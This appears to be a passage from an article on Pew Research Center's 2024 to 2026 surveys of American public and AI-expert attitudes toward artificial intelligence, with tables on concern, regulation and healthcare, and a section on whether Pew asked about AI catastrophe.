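Kennedy left Pew in 2025 after two decades. Ipsos (2025) announced on 9 July that he had joined its public affairs division as senior vice president and lead US pollster. His name was still in the byline of Pew's energy report that June, so he probably left shortly before the announcement. He already knew Ipsos, which managed the American Trends Panel for Pew at the time of the AI awareness survey.

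## Surveys of the public and AI experts, 2025 and 2026

Alec Tyson left Pew for Ipsos in 2025, while Kennedy stayed on the science and society team. By October 2026, Galen Stocking had become the team's associate director, according to the credits Pasquini lists, and Eileen Yam was still its director. Kennedy's AI surveys from these years focus more on what people expect from AI than on what they know about it. For one of the surveys, people who work on AI also answered the same questions.

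### The public and the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 with a survey of 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The researchers also interviewed 30 of the experts at length. Colleen McClain is a senior researcher at Pew, and her coauthors Jeffrey Gottfried and Monica Anderson lead its research on the internet and technology.

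| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
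| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

People could also answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative, or that they were not sure, so the 17% figure does not mean that everyone else expected harm. A third of the public did not know whether AI would help or harm them personally.

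The public and AI experts disagreed most about whether AI would do good overall. They mostly agreed about specific risks, such as AI spreading false information. The experts were not always more optimistic about jobs. While 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, about three quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

Some of the gap may come from experience. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had used one, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. While 79% of the experts said that people in the US interact with AI several times a day or more, only 27% of the public said that they did so themselves. This fits the evidence from Kennedy's awareness scale that many people use AI without noticing it.

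### Who counted as an expert?

Pew compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, found email addresses for those who lived in the US, and asked them to confirm that they worked on AI or a related subject. It did not weight their answers because weighting requires reliable figures for the whole population, which nobody has for AI experts. McClain and colleagues therefore caution that the results represent only the experts who replied.

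The published figures allow a rough check of how much this matters. Of the experts who replied, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If *m* is the share of men, the overall figure of 56% implies that

63*m* + 36(1 − *m*) = 56, so *m* ≈ 0.74.

About three quarters of these experts were therefore men. If men and women had been equally represented and had given the same answers, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive effect, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Even the women in the expert survey were twice as likely as the public to expect one, so the mix of men and women cannot explain a gap this wide.

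Other results depend more on the mix of experts surveyed. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The overall figure, 55%, is much closer to the academics' answer, probably because more of them were surveyed. An equal mix would have given about 50%, and a sample drawn mostly from industry would have given less than half.

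The choice of conferences affects this mix. Academics present papers as part of their job, but many engineers who build AI products never speak at a conference. Pew included conferences on business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, which must have broadened the range of views. But a different set of 21 conferences could have produced a warier or more enthusiastic group.

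The survey shows that experts were more optimistic than the public in 2024, but it can't show that learning what experts know would make the public more optimistic. People who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and their income may depend on its success.

### Concern since 2021

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked the public whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The table gives the results from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The columns on the right show the share of two age groups who are more concerned.

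| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the national increase came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. Concern was still 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and rose as chatbots spread and drew publicity. The timing makes chatbots a likely cause, though the question does not cover people's reasons for concern.

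The national figure has barely moved since 2023 because changes among age groups cancelled out. Concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even for single age groups.

Young adults are also the group that has heard most about AI, so the trend among them is evidence against the idea that concern fades as people become familiar with the technology. The 2022 results might have suggested that it does, since people who scored high on the awareness scale were less worried than those who scored low.

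Fear for their jobs may be part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the national figure rose from 64% to 71%. Job fears cannot be the whole reason, because people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses (from 69% to 72%) but grew less concerned about AI overall.

### What Americans would let AI do

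Kennedy was first author on *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, which Pew Research Center published in September 2025. He wrote it with Yam, Emma Kikuchi, Isabelle Pula and Javier Fuentes, using a survey of 5,023 adults conducted that June. In the survey, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high.

Pew also asked whether AI would make people better or worse at four things:

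| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

Younger adults were more pessimistic here too. Among those under 30, 61% expected AI to harm creative thinking, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over.

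People who rated the risks as high could explain why in their own words. They most often said that AI would weaken human skills and connections. This is useful evidence because they weren't choosing from a list. But earlier questions in a survey can influence answers, and this survey also asked about skills and relationships.

Despite these fears, nearly three quarters were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Majorities also thought that AI should play at least a small role in several kinds of work:

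- forecasting the weather (74%)
- searching for financial crimes (70%)
- searching for fraud in claims for government benefits (70%)
- developing new medicines (66%)
- identifying suspects in a crime (61%)

A smaller share, 46%, accepted a role for AI in mental health support. About two thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% said the same about advising people on their faith in God. The accepted uses mostly involve searching large datasets, while the rejected ones involve intimate parts of life. Some accepted uses still carry high stakes, since a wrongly identified suspect could go to prison.

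No more than about a third of people wanted AI to play a big role in any of these areas, so many of the 74% who supported its use in weather forecasting wanted it to play only a small one.

A companion article by Kennedy and Yam, *From political speeches to songs*, covers seven cases in which a person learns only afterwards that AI was involved.

### Regulation

In the 2024 surveys, about six in ten members of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) shared this worry. But 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. One academic Pew interviewed said of congressional hearings on AI that "they don't understand it at all".

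Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) updated some of these figures in *Americans and AI 2026*, a report Kennedy did not co-author. They surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had risen to 67%.

The overall rise was small because the parties moved in opposite directions. Low confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so many people were probably judging the current administration rather than the government's knowledge of AI. Answers on whether America was losing ground in science changed in a similar way.

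In 2024, Democrats and Republicans trusted companies about equally to develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in them to do so. About two thirds of all adults thought AI was advancing too fast, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

About half of adults said they used chatbots, up from the third who said in 2024 that they had ever used one. Pew reworded the question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

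### Did Pew ask about catastrophe?

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, with catastrophic results. Pew's main questions about risk in these reports deal with more familiar harms. McClain and colleagues report on seven specific concerns:

- inaccurate information
- impersonation
- misuse of personal data
- job loss
- less connection between people
- biased decisions
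- people not understanding what AI can do

Neither loss of human control over AI systems nor a catastrophe caused by AI is among them. In these reports, "control" has a more personal meaning. In 2024, 59% of the public thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives. Someone could give that answer because of an airport face scanner or an unwanted chatbot, without fearing that AI will disobey its makers.

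The April 2025 report has two questions that come closer, on whether AI will be able to think on its own and whether people could trust it with important decisions. Neither directly measures how many people fear a disaster.

Open-ended questions let respondents raise the subject themselves. Gottfried and colleagues asked what technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including "The Terminator". That film is about machines that try to wipe out humanity, but people who named it did not necessarily expect this to happen.

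Many of the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high were thinking of lost skills and weaker relationships, so that figure does not measure how many fear an AI catastrophe. The survey also does not show that few people fear one, because it had no question about that fear.

### AI in healthcare

Kennedy was on the research team for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), but not in the byline. In the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, while 30% would be comfortable. Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*, adds that 10% were not sure and that adults under 30 were the least comfortable age group, at 23%.

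Kennedy also worked on an earlier report on the subject, Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), which used the December 2022 survey. In that survey, too, 60% were uncomfortable, but 39% were comfortable. The comfortable share was 9 points lower in the later survey, though this may not mean that comfort fell.

The two questions differed, however. The 2022 version (published in full in Pew Research Center, 2023) offered four answers, from "very comfortable" to "very uncomfortable", with no "not sure" option. It also referred to a provider who "relied on" AI, which sounds stronger than one who "used" it. If everyone who was unsure in 2026 had chosen "comfortable", the share who were comfortable would have been 40%, almost the same as in 2022. If the unsure had split like everyone else, it would have been 33%. Comfort may therefore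 have fallen substantially or not at all.

A question about patients' health allows a better comparison over time, and Yam and colleagues treat it as a trend. In 2026, 37% expected AI to lead to better health outcomes and 36% expected worse ones, compared with 38% and 33% in 2022. As with the concerned-or-excited question, the age groups moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 who expected worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of those aged 65 and over who expected better ones rose by 8 points, to 42%. Views also differed by income, with 55% of upper-income adults expecting better outcomes, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults.

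Opinion also varied across the eight tasks that Yam and colleagues asked about. For translation, 52% were open to AI if a human did a final review, and another 26% would let it work alone. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI at all, and only 5% would let it decide alone.

Questions about specific tasks can give a very different impression from a general question. In the 2022 survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a provider who relied on AI, but 65% of those asked about skin cancer said they would want AI used in their own screening. Only 20% would want to use a chatbot for mental health support. The 60% figure is a reasonable measure of general unease but a poor guide to whether patients would turn down a particular test.
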